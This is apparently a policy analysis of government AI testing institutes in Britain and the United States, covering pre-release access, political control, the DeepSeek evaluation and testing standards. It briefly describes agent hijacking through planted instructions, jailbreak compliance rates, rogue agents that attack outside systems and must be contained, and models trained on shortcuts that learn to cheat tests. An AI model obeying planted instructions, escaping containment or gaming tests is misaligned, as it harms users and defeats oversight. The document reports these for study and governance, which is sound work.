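President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview. The order also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but its third section is the part that concerns access to models. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process, which works as follows:

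1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The agencies measure its hacking abilities with a classified benchmark.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, decides whether the model passes the threshold, after consulting other officials.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners".
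5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days are a maximum and end when the model is released to trusted partners, which may happen before the public release. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed the government 90 days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. The final order states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, permit or clearance for releasing a model.

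The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. NIST, which includes CAISI, has only a consultative role in designing the process.

It makes sense to involve the NSA because its staff know how states attack computer networks. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same director both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes having the assessments checked by federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. The extra step would take time, which matters when the whole window is 30 days.

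### The framework since August

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had still not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) or by 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). According to Conner, outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

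Unnamed people told Politico that the vetting would apply only to the most capable American models and exempt cheaper ones, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. If so, the framework also leaves out Chinese open-weight models, which the NSA can test without anyone's permission.

Semafor's columnist partly defended the secrecy. He argued that the science is too young for the government to have a reliable test to hide, and that the main purpose is to give it a head start in hacking and defence, which any state would want to keep private. This is a reason to keep the test questions and results secret, but it does not explain why the rules must be secret too.

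In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) points out that the American government has long published thresholds in its export rules, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Companies could work out whether the rules applied to them without learning how the government broke codes. A similar public threshold for AI would be harder to define, because nobody can determine a model's hacking ability from its specifications. The government could still publish a rough screen based on computing power, or at least the deadlines and the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

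### What a company loses by refusing

In Britain, a company that refuses access breaks no law, but it loses the benefit of the institute's tests and may face criticism from MPs and the press. A company confident in its own testing might refuse anyway, especially if it wants to launch quickly.

Refusal could have much worse consequences for a company in the United States. According to a law-firm analysis published by Mondaq, staying out of the framework carries "risks of national security scrutiny and reputational cost". A company that stays out would presumably also lose the chance to help choose its trusted partners through the framework.

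The warning became more credible on 12 June, ten days after the order, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The controls barred foreigners from using Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026), and the models became unavailable to all public users. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted nineteen days.

Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had requested this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such steps amount to licensing. The think tank often opposes the Trump administration, but the account of the government's request comes from OpenAI itself.

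The Anthropic case is weaker evidence about testing, because the government does not seem to have punished the company for refusing a test. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the decision was apparently triggered by a report from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards, and was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. An essay in the Harvard Law Review also questioned whether export rules covered the situation. The government might therefore have treated a fully cooperative company the same way.

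Still, other developers learned that the government could and would take a model off the market. The threat probably makes them more cooperative, whether or not the government intends it to. It could also be abused. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the choice of trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. The Department of Defense had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company had sued.

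### The dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. American bodies had tested it beforehand, but UK AISI had not. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. De Zoete wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, that Anthropic had said "no organisations outside of the US" had access. De Zoete also confirmed that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

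On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold the new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Neither company responded to ITPro's questions before ITPro published its article.

On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The reports had not mentioned Google, which makes Gemini. The Indian Express noted that he did not list all the models, and that ministers had never confirmed any general loss of access.

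The table separates the claims by who made them.

| Claim | Source | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | De Zoete's letter | Confirmed by a named official |
| UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | De Zoete's letter | Confirmed by a named official |
| The refusal was part of a "wider protectionist shift" by US companies | Unnamed UK officials, in the Financial Times | An opinion about motives |
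| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test first | Unnamed sources and an unnamed senior US official, in Politico | Likely, but neither company had confirmed it |
| UK AISI was testing the latest models by 12 October | Narayan's statement | Confirmed, but only Gemini 4 Argon named |
| Access returned after 17 days | The Telegraph, cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri | Plausible, but the statement named none of the withheld models |

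The figure of 17 days, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri repeat, seems to be the time between Politico's report on 24 September and the Telegraph's on 11 October. The actual gap in access may be different, since it could have begun with Mythos 5.1 or before the September launches. The institute had OpenAI's newest model by 1 December, when it published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

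The unnamed US official told Politico that testing at home first was "our policy with every new frontier model". UK AISI tested Astra before release, which could still fit that policy if American agencies had finished with the model early enough. But when a launch is close, the institute may not get access until the model is public.

Once Opus 5.5 was on sale, UK AISI could presumably use it like any other customer. But the institute would still have lacked access to a version without safeguards, and it had missed the chance to report faults before the model's release.

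### Whether voluntary access works

Supporters of voluntary access argue that companies show more to a tester they trust than to one they fear, and a good deal of evidence supports them. Developers have repeatedly lent out models without safeguards, which could do serious damage if they leaked, and OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its software for outside tests. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it would be hard to compel the company's engineers to be helpful.

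Trust is probably not the only reason companies cooperate, though. They also want to avoid stricter laws, and since June they have had reason to fear the US government. If fear explains much of their cooperation, powers to compel them would harm it less than supporters expect.

Opponents reply that voluntary access fails when it is most needed, because companies have the most reason to refuse when a model is dangerous or a launch is urgent. Their best example is Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had limited to approved partners amid security concerns. But Astra is a counterexample from the same month, because UK AISI tested it before release, and American testers received even Mythos 5.1. Two cases are too few to show that access fails more often for dangerous models, but they do show that a foreign institute cannot predict which models it will get, which makes it hard to plan tests that take weeks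 to prepare.

The Congressional Research Service sees a similar weakness in the American framework, which could leave gaps if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. A writer for Just Security called the classified benchmark a sound basis for reviewing models but thought that making the process voluntary undermined it. Another Just Security analysis argued that requiring permits would need authority from Congress.

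Both sides treat access mainly as a matter between a tester and a company, but the September dispute also involved the companies' own government. If Politico's account is right, OpenAI and Anthropic could have trusted UK AISI completely and still withheld their models. A British law requiring tests before sale would not have solved this. A company that the US government had told to wait could not have satisfied both governments, and would probably have launched later in Britain. It would then be up to the two governments to settle the order of testing.

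Britain has little to bargain with in such talks except the quality of its testing. Narayan said he was confident of continued access but acknowledged that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Working with them can spread the cost of developing tests but cannot give Britain early access to an American model.

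## Companies, ministers and interest groups: who influences an institute

A safety institute depends on companies for access to models and on ministers for almost everything else. Complete independence is not a sensible aim, since a public body should answer to someone. But an institute's findings are worth little if the people they embarrass can change or bury them. Five questions help to judge how likely that is:

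1. Who pays for the institute? Staff may hesitate to criticise someone who can cut next year's budget.
2. Who appoints and dismisses its head? A director who can lose the job overnight has a reason to keep quiet.
3. Who chooses what it tests? Accurate results can still mislead if someone else picks only convenient subjects.
4. Who can stop it from publishing?
5. Where do its staff come from, and where do they go next? Testers may go easy on a former employer, or on a company they hope to join.

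| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The government, though companies help fund one research programme | Congress, through NIST |
| Head | The government | The Commerce Department, but the White House removed one director |
| Choice of tests | The institute, within a remit from ministers and subject to companies' consent | The institute, within the president's AI plan and subject to companies' consent |
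| Power to stop publication | Ministers, since no law protects the institute's right to publish | White House officials, who used it in June 2026 |
| Staff | AI companies, universities, intelligence agencies | AI companies, universities, other agencies |

The two columns look alike because neither institute has a law of its own to protect it. The main difference so far is how the two governments have used their power.

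UK AISI regularly publishes findings that embarrass companies, such as that it gets past the safeguards of every system it tests. It has also published its own mistakes, including the router error in Zero Energy. Cases in which it embarrassed ministers are harder to find. Its letter of November 2026 was alarming, but the prime minister had asked the institute to publish it and used it to support his policy. Nobody outside government knows what would happen to a letter that contradicted him.

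*From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises the fear that close ties with developers could lead to "regulatory capture", in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to watch. An institute without legal powers cannot avoid these ties, because it needs developers' goodwill to get their models. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also back the Alignment Project, a research fund that UK AISI launched in 2025. Their contributions pay for outside research, not for tests of Anthropic's models, so the concern is modest, but the institute would be in a weaker position if it came to rely on them.

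### From safety to security in Britain

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would also work more closely with defence scientists and the national security agencies. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

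Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the exclusion of bias and warned that a narrower remit could leave many harms to people and society unaddressed. The timing also raised suspicion, because Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit days earlier. The new name suited an American administration that disliked talk of AI safety. It is plausible that Britain chose the name for that reason, but hard to prove.

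The institute's name changed more than its work did. Kyle said the work would not change, and most of the institute's tests already concerned weapons and hacking. It also kept some research that has little to do with security in the ordinary sense, such as the 2026 study of persuasion. The bias decision still matters for the third question, because it shows that a minister can remove a subject from the institute's agenda with a press release.

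### Three names in America

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center's new mandate still included testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but it also told the center to assess foreign AI systems and guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad.

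NIST (2026) listed five aims for CAISI in slides for an advisory committee in March 2026. It was to support the adoption of AI in the American economy, shape conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI, track competition with China, support secure deployment, and protect American AI from adversaries. None of the five aims mentions safety, although the same slides describe tests for dangerous abilities.

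In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI, and days later the White House asked him to resign. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. Some officials linked the decision to the administration's feud with the company.

Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official described the appointment as interim from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since also served as the centre's acting head.

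In June, a week after President Trump signed the executive order on model testing, White House officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out the order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, attributes this to people familiar with the matter, who also said that White House officials had made CAISI take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

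The halt was not complete. On 17 July NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3. Officials may have relaxed the halt, but it seems more likely that they never meant it to cover Chinese models, because a public report on a Chinese model doesn't reveal any abilities of American models that security agencies might want to keep secret.

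In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five Democratic senators also wrote to the administration that month. They wanted a public, predictable process for restricting access to advanced models, and warned that unexplained interventions could drive customers to Chinese alternatives.

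CAISI got its third name, CAISSI, because the president preferred a different term for artificial intelligence. The last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence", which Trump adopted as the new term in an order signed on 29 September. The order's stated reason, quoted in RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), is that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the older term was coined. In the institute's documents, "SI" therefore covers ordinary chatbots and does not mean that anyone has built a machine far cleverer than people.

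Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force* names four leaders, including Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who requested anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so neither the request nor its practical effect is certain.

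### Guidance without assessments

The Associated Press also wrote that CAISSI had "stopped publishing its research". The claim is too broad if "research" includes guidance. In mid-October NIST and two security agencies published practices for handling incidents in which AI agents go out of control during training or testing. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on a draft guide to uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

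Guidance on how others should test models, however, cannot embarrass a particular company. As of early December, CAISI does not seem to have assessed a named model since its summer reports on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Its recent publications therefore don't help a customer choose between American models.

A legal duty to publish might help, but it doesn't guarantee that reports stay public. The law requires the Pentagon's weapons-testing office to post its annual reports online, but Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office took them off its public website and that readers now need a Defense Department card. An official justified the removal by saying that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses. The Defense Secretary had earlier ordered cuts that removed about 74 per cent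 of the office's staff.

The case is relevant to H.R. 9363, a bipartisan bill to establish CAISI in law. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. A law would make the centre harder to abolish or rename, but it would guarantee publication only if members of Congress were willing to enforce it. The weapons office had been publishing for years when its reports disappeared.

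### What closeness to the president can bring

Critics of the new reporting line fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others reply that an institute near the president would gain prominence and perhaps money. Their case is reasonable, because CAISI did not do well at a distance from the president. The national security memorandum of June 2026 mentioned security officials in its passage on AI threats but not the centre, and the centre's annual budget had stayed the same for three years.

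Britain's example suggests that an institute can be close to political leaders and report openly, at least when those leaders want the reports published. UK AISI is probably part of the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and can write directly to the prime minister. It has far more money than CAISSI and still publishes.

The American evidence is less encouraging, because the promised benefits are still mostly hypothetical. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In November the centre still had $10 million. The bill provides $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. He proposed that sum in an amendment but withdrew it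 because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed.

The arrangement's informality is also a problem because it can hide interference. If a White House official telephones a tester and suggests a milder sentence, probably nobody else will know, whereas a minister's formal rejection of a report may leave a document that Congress or a court can request. An open reporting line, with a rule that testers settle the technical findings, would offer the same access to the president with less room for quiet interference.

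### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek is a hard case because the measurements may be sound even though the government had a commercial interest in the result. DeepSeek's R1 model became famous in January 2025 for its low cost. That May, according to LatestLY's *US Lawmakers Urge AI Safety Institute to Counter China's Growing AI Threat*, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee on competition with China asked Lutnick to have the institute compare Chinese models with American ones. In his AI Action Plan that July, the president told the Commerce Department to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

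CAISI published its results on 30 September. It had tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, while CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. The main results were:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking | The best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
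| Cost | One American model cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance |
| Agent hijacking | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | The same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models |
| Political content | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives |

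Agent hijacking means planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker. A business that wants an agent to handle its post should care a great deal about this result, whichever government paid for the test. But it also needs to know the actual rates, because a twelvefold ratio could mean that DeepSeek's agents obeyed 12 per cent of such instructions and the American agents 1 per cent, or that they obeyed 60 per cent and 5 per cent.

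The jailbreaking result shows a large difference between the models as released. The difference matters less for determined criminals, who can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, as CAISI acknowledged in its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2. The cost comparison depends on which American model the testers pick and what it costs to run DeepSeek's models, which companies can also run on their own computers.

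The political test is the most obvious sign of a national aim. It has some value, because many buyers would want to know if a model repeats a foreign government's claims. But an impartial study of political influence would also have checked whether American models favour American official positions. Without that check, CAISI's results cover only one side, even if it measured every answer correctly.

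Lutnick then presented the report as proof that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The benchmarks support the narrower claim that the American models tested did better than the DeepSeek models tested on most of the selected benchmarks in 2025.

A sound measurement can serve a national commercial aim, since a government that believes its companies make better products has good reason to measure them accurately. It is unclear what the American government would have done if DeepSeek had outperformed the American models. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is slightly reassuring, because it reported that the model seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than other Chinese open-weight models, but finding one Chinese model safer than another does not harm American sales.

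NIST's slides describe agreements under which CAISI shares test results confidentially with leading developers so that they can improve their safeguards. The weaknesses of Chinese models, however, appear in public reports. Part of the reason is legitimate, since a company needs time to fix a fault before criminals learn of it. Still, a foreign government that reads only the public reports will see far more about Chinese faults than American ones.

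In a February 2026 statement about the International Network, NIST (2026) promised that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for high standards of measurement. Other countries can reasonably trust CAISI's individual figures, especially those from public benchmarks that they can rerun on downloaded models, but they have much less reason to rely on its choice of comparisons when deciding which models to buy.

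### How companies and other groups get a hearing

Companies can influence an institute by supplying material it needs, without threatening or paying it. More than 290 organisations belong to NIST's AI Consortium, and CAISI has separate partnerships with METR, Scale AI, the research organisation RAND, universities and others. Such agreements can give CAISI private benchmarks and company data on how people use AI. An organisation that provides a benchmark influences what the institute can measure. Scale AI sells services to AI developers, and Meta bought 49 per cent of it in 2025, so an institute that uses Scale AI's tests on Meta's rivals should disclose the connection.

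Consultation is more open, since anyone may reply. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI sought public comments on its draft practices for automated tests until 31 March 2026. It received about 400 replies to a separate request about the security of AI agents. The November guide allows 90 days for comments. But a large developer can assign engineers and lawyers to write a response, while a tenants' group may not hear about the consultation.

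Guidance can favour the industry's viewpoint even when nobody intends it to. The October practices on incidents mainly address organisations that train or test advanced agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that the practices neglect the outside organisations whose systems the agents attacked. He estimates that about half of the incidents developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. His company would benefit if more businesses worried about such attacks, but the gap is real if victims have to look elsewhere for advice.

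Companies sometimes lobby to strengthen a testing institute. In June 2026 OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and pressed officials to preserve its role. David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow deployment. OpenAI had practical reasons for its position. It already worked with CAISI, and might prefer a civilian body it knew to security agencies that could delay a launch. A well-funded voluntary tester might also make Congress less eager to create a regulator. These interests do not make OpenAI's argument wrong, and supporters of strict regulation also want more money for the institute.

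Researchers who specialise in AI safety are also an interest group. In December 2023, leading members of the House science committee worried that the new institute would give grants to outside bodies without enough transparency. In a letter excerpted in Focus Technica's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding*, they complained that findings in the field were often "self-referential" and lacked expert criticism. Open competitions and published results would address much of this concern.

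Staff exchange is harder to manage because the people who can test a frontier model have often helped to build one. Kratsios wants technical experts to join government for "tours of duty", since private companies pay more. These experts could be lenient towards companies that might hire them next, although company safety teams also value a reputation for finding serious faults.

The usual protections against conflicts of interest are a temporary ban on handling a former employer's models and a waiting period before taking a job with a company whose models one has tested. Burns's dismissal followed no such rule, at least publicly. Disqualifying directors for past employment at any AI company would rule out people from OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic, including many of the institute's best candidates, and applying the rule only to Anthropic would make it a political test.

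### The harms outside the agenda

Many civil-society groups think the institutes study the wrong dangers, or at least too few. AI can already harm people when a program unfairly rejects job applicants, a company uses it to monitor workers, or a chatbot leaks private information. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the administration's focus on national security overshadowed consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He also objected that officials make decisions very important to the public without explaining them.

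Labour gets particularly little attention. The AI Action Plan asks NIST to help measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. Such measurements would show an employer whether an accountant finishes the books faster with AI, but not whether the firm then dismisses two of her colleagues or gives her an impossible workload.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, raises a more basic objection by asking what government testing is for if companies are also setting up internal teams and hiring external evaluators. One answer is that a public institute can examine subjects that no company would pay an evaluator to study. This answer becomes a criticism of institutes that leave out bias, because developers have little commercial reason to search for it thoroughly.

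Defenders of the institutes reply that, in the division of labour Araujo and colleagues described, other agencies deal with such harms. Secret knowledge about weapons is also of little use in studying unfair hiring. This defence has some merit. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself argues that safety depends on the setting in which a model is used, which suggests that testing a model for bias outside that setting would reveal only part of the problem. An equality regulator that can inspect an employer's records is better placed to find out whom a hiring program rejected.

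But a safety institute can often get access to unreleased models, which an equality regulator usually cannot. UK AISI could run a set of bias tests alongside its other automated tests at modest cost and pass worrying results to the relevant regulator, without becoming an expert on employment law. The strongest argument against this is that the institute may have only a few weeks with a model, and missing a bioweapons risk could be far worse than missing a bias.

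The reply also holds only if the other agencies are free to do the work. In the United States, the president has used the Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many organisations use. CAISI can therefore hardly leave those subjects to the rest of NIST.

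## How testing practice becomes guidance and standards

Most organisations that test AI models will never work with a safety institute, but they can still use its methods. A method that spreads widely may become part of an official guideline, then a formal standard, then law, though it can stop at any stage or skip one. The table defines the stages and applies them to the practice of reporting elicitation effort, which is the work and computing power used to get a model to perform well.

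| Stage | Who has to follow it | Reporting elicitation effort, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Method: what one team does | Only that team | Established: UK AISI publishes its token budgets |
| Recommended practice: what practitioners advise one another to do | Nobody | Established |
| Voluntary guideline: a public body's written advice | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it | Partly covered by a NIST draft |
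| Formal standard: a specification adopted by a recognised standards body | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it | Apparently none yet |
| Legal requirement | Everyone the law covers | Indirect at most |

UK AISI and METR both treat the computing budget as information readers need, and Paskov and colleagues want testers to document their computing setup. The next stage is a guideline, and in January 2026 the American institute, then called CAISI, released a draft of one, NIST AI 800-2. It covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results (Smith 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). Elicitation effort is relevant to both running a test and reporting it.

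No standards body seems to have adopted a standard for reporting elicitation effort. The practice is nevertheless close to a legal requirement in Europe, where the EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories for state-of-the-art elicitation. It is a well-established recommendation that is only starting to become a guideline.

A guideline can become binding without passing through a standards body. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* gives the example of NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures that federal procurement rules require contractors to use. The same could happen with AI testing. If an American agency required bidders to report their test conditions as NIST advises, companies that wanted the contract would have to comply, although the guideline itself would still be voluntary.

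### Inspect

Software can spread a practice faster than a document can, because people who use the software follow much of the practice automatically. UK AISI released its testing framework, Inspect, in May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has four main parts:

- The dataset is the list of tasks. Each entry contains what the model will see and usually the correct answer or a description of success.
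- The solver is the procedure that produces an answer. A simple solver sends the question to the model once. A more elaborate one lets the model use tools, run programs in an isolated environment and check its own work.
- The scorer compares the answer with the target. It may look for an exact match or ask another language model to grade the answer.
- The log records the run, including the settings, the messages, the scores and the number of tokens used.

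Because the parts are separate, testers can change one and keep the others. Suppose a model finds 40 of 100 hidden security flaws with a simple solver and 65 with one that provides tools. The dataset, scorer and model are the same, so apart from chance variation, the extra 25 come from elicitation. If the testers had also changed the questions, they would not know how much of the improvement came from the tools.

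The log also makes it easy to report some of the elicitation effort. A tester can copy the token count from it, and a colleague can use it to check exactly what the model did. The log does not include how many weeks the team spent improving its prompts before the final run, so the testers have to report that separately.

Two institutes using Inspect can run the same dataset with different solvers or budgets and get very different scores, so using Inspect does not by itself make results comparable. Shared software can also spread mistakes. If a widely used scorer rejects correct answers, several institutes will get the same low result, and their agreement will seem to confirm it.

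The evidence that others use Inspect is fairly good. Cavanaugh and Camilleri found users among other national institutes and independent testers. METR moved its time-horizon tests to Inspect from its own software, Vivaria, which is stronger evidence because METR already had a working alternative and switching took effort. The main public evidence that the leading AI companies use Inspect internally is UK AISI's own statements. Download counts are not conclusive, since one automated system that reinstalls the software every night can add hundreds of downloads a year.

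### Training, grants and the consortium

People also learn testing methods through courses. ARENA, a London training programme for people who want to work on AI safety, teaches students to build evaluations with Inspect. A graduate who joins a company or another institute that uses Inspect can start work without learning a new system.

In the United States, under the president's AI Action Plan, NIST must hold meetings at least twice a year where people can share what they have learned about building evaluations. NIST must also publish guidelines to help federal agencies test AI systems themselves (NIST, 2026). An agency that buys a system for sorting benefit claims could then test it on the kinds of claims it handles, which CAISI doesn't have time to do for every agency.

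Grants influence practice less directly. UK AISI has paid outside researchers to write new evaluations, which gives them a reason to learn what the institute considers a good test. No independent study seems to have measured how much this has changed the way they work on other projects.

NIST's consortium, now called the NIST SI Consortium, lets outside organisations comment on guidance before publication. It divides some of its work among task groups, including Task Group 8, which covers the capabilities, monitoring and containment of AI agents. Members of that group commented on the incident-handling practices that NIST and two security agencies published in October 2026, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

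These ten practices are arranged in five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. For example, an organisation should confirm that it has contained an agent before letting it resume work, so that the agent can't continue an attack through a route that staff have not yet closed. The agencies based the practices partly on NIST's guide to ordinary cybersecurity incidents, so a company with a security team can adapt its procedures instead of writing new ones.

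The task group's comments show that the consortium contributes to guidance, but not that its members follow it. Evidence of influence abroad is also limited. NIST reported that the International Network's preliminary consensus on automated evaluations reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its benchmark draft. However, this is NIST's own account of its influence, and the other members may have reached similar conclusions independently.

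### The American draft on uplift studies

On 24 November 2026 CAISSI published the initial public draft of NIST SP 2400-801, its voluntary guide to uplift studies. NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027 and can change the draft in response.

The guide covers a kind of test that NIST's earlier drafts largely leave out. In AI 800-2, CAISI noted that automated benchmarks work best for structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers, and less well when people take part. AI 800-3, which NIST published in February 2026, covers the statistics of benchmark scores (Jamison, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, 2026). In August NIST added a draft four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026).

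Uplift studies need guidance because they borrow the randomised trial from medicine, and some of its assumptions fit AI badly. In a drug trial, the drug stays the same throughout, and patients who receive a placebo usually cannot get it elsewhere. During an uplift study, a developer may replace the model halfway through, and people in the comparison group may have a chatbot on their phones.

The table lists four such problems. The remedies are ordinary measures from trial design, and checking for them is one way to judge whether guidance on uplift studies is adequate.

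| Problem | Effect on the result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes during the study | The result is an average over different models | Record the version and keep it fixed |
| The comparison group gets help from AI | The model's benefit looks too small | Decide which tools are allowed and check what people use |
| Participants differ in their skill with AI | A weak result may reflect poor prompting | Measure this skill first and offer training |
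| Very few participants finish the task | The study cannot distinguish a large effect from none | Try out the tasks first and plan to measure partial progress |

The Active Site trial, in which very few novices finished, shows why the last problem matters. If the researchers had learned how hard the tasks were from a small pilot, they could have chosen easier ones, recruited more people or registered a measure of partial progress in advance.

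Keeping the model fixed during a study makes the comparison cleaner, but the model may be out of date when the results appear. A study with an eight-week laboratory phase and several months of analysis can easily fall a generation behind. As a compromise, researchers could finish the main study with the original model and repeat a small part with its successor. This would show whether the old result is still roughly right, although a small repeat could miss a moderate change.

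Guidance on uplift studies could be useful well beyond weapons research. In March 2026 NIST announced that a research collaboration involving CAISI would inform voluntary standards and best practices on measuring the effects of AI, including "workforce or productivity uplift". The basic design is the same whether a study measures how well novices grow cells or how fast accountants close the books. Mistakes have different consequences, though. An employer wastes money if it overestimates a productivity gain, but a government may leave people unprotected if it underestimates a gain in dangerous skills.

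### The British guidance on training and evaluation

In October 2026, UK AISI published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026). The inclusion of training is significant because the institute's 2024 advice mainly covered how to evaluate a model once a tester has access to it.

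Some faults in an evaluation begin during training. The developer may have accidentally trained the model on the test questions, or rewarded it for passing programming tasks through shortcuts, which could teach it to cheat in later tests. An outside tester, who usually cannot observe training, might suspect either fault from the results but would have trouble proving it without the training records. Developers can search the training data for test questions and inspect tasks that the model solved with suspicious ease.

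Another gap can appear when a developer trains a model further after testing it. Developers could largely solve this problem by linking every result to an exact version and repeating the most important tests after further training. This would take time just before a launch, when developers have the least to spare.

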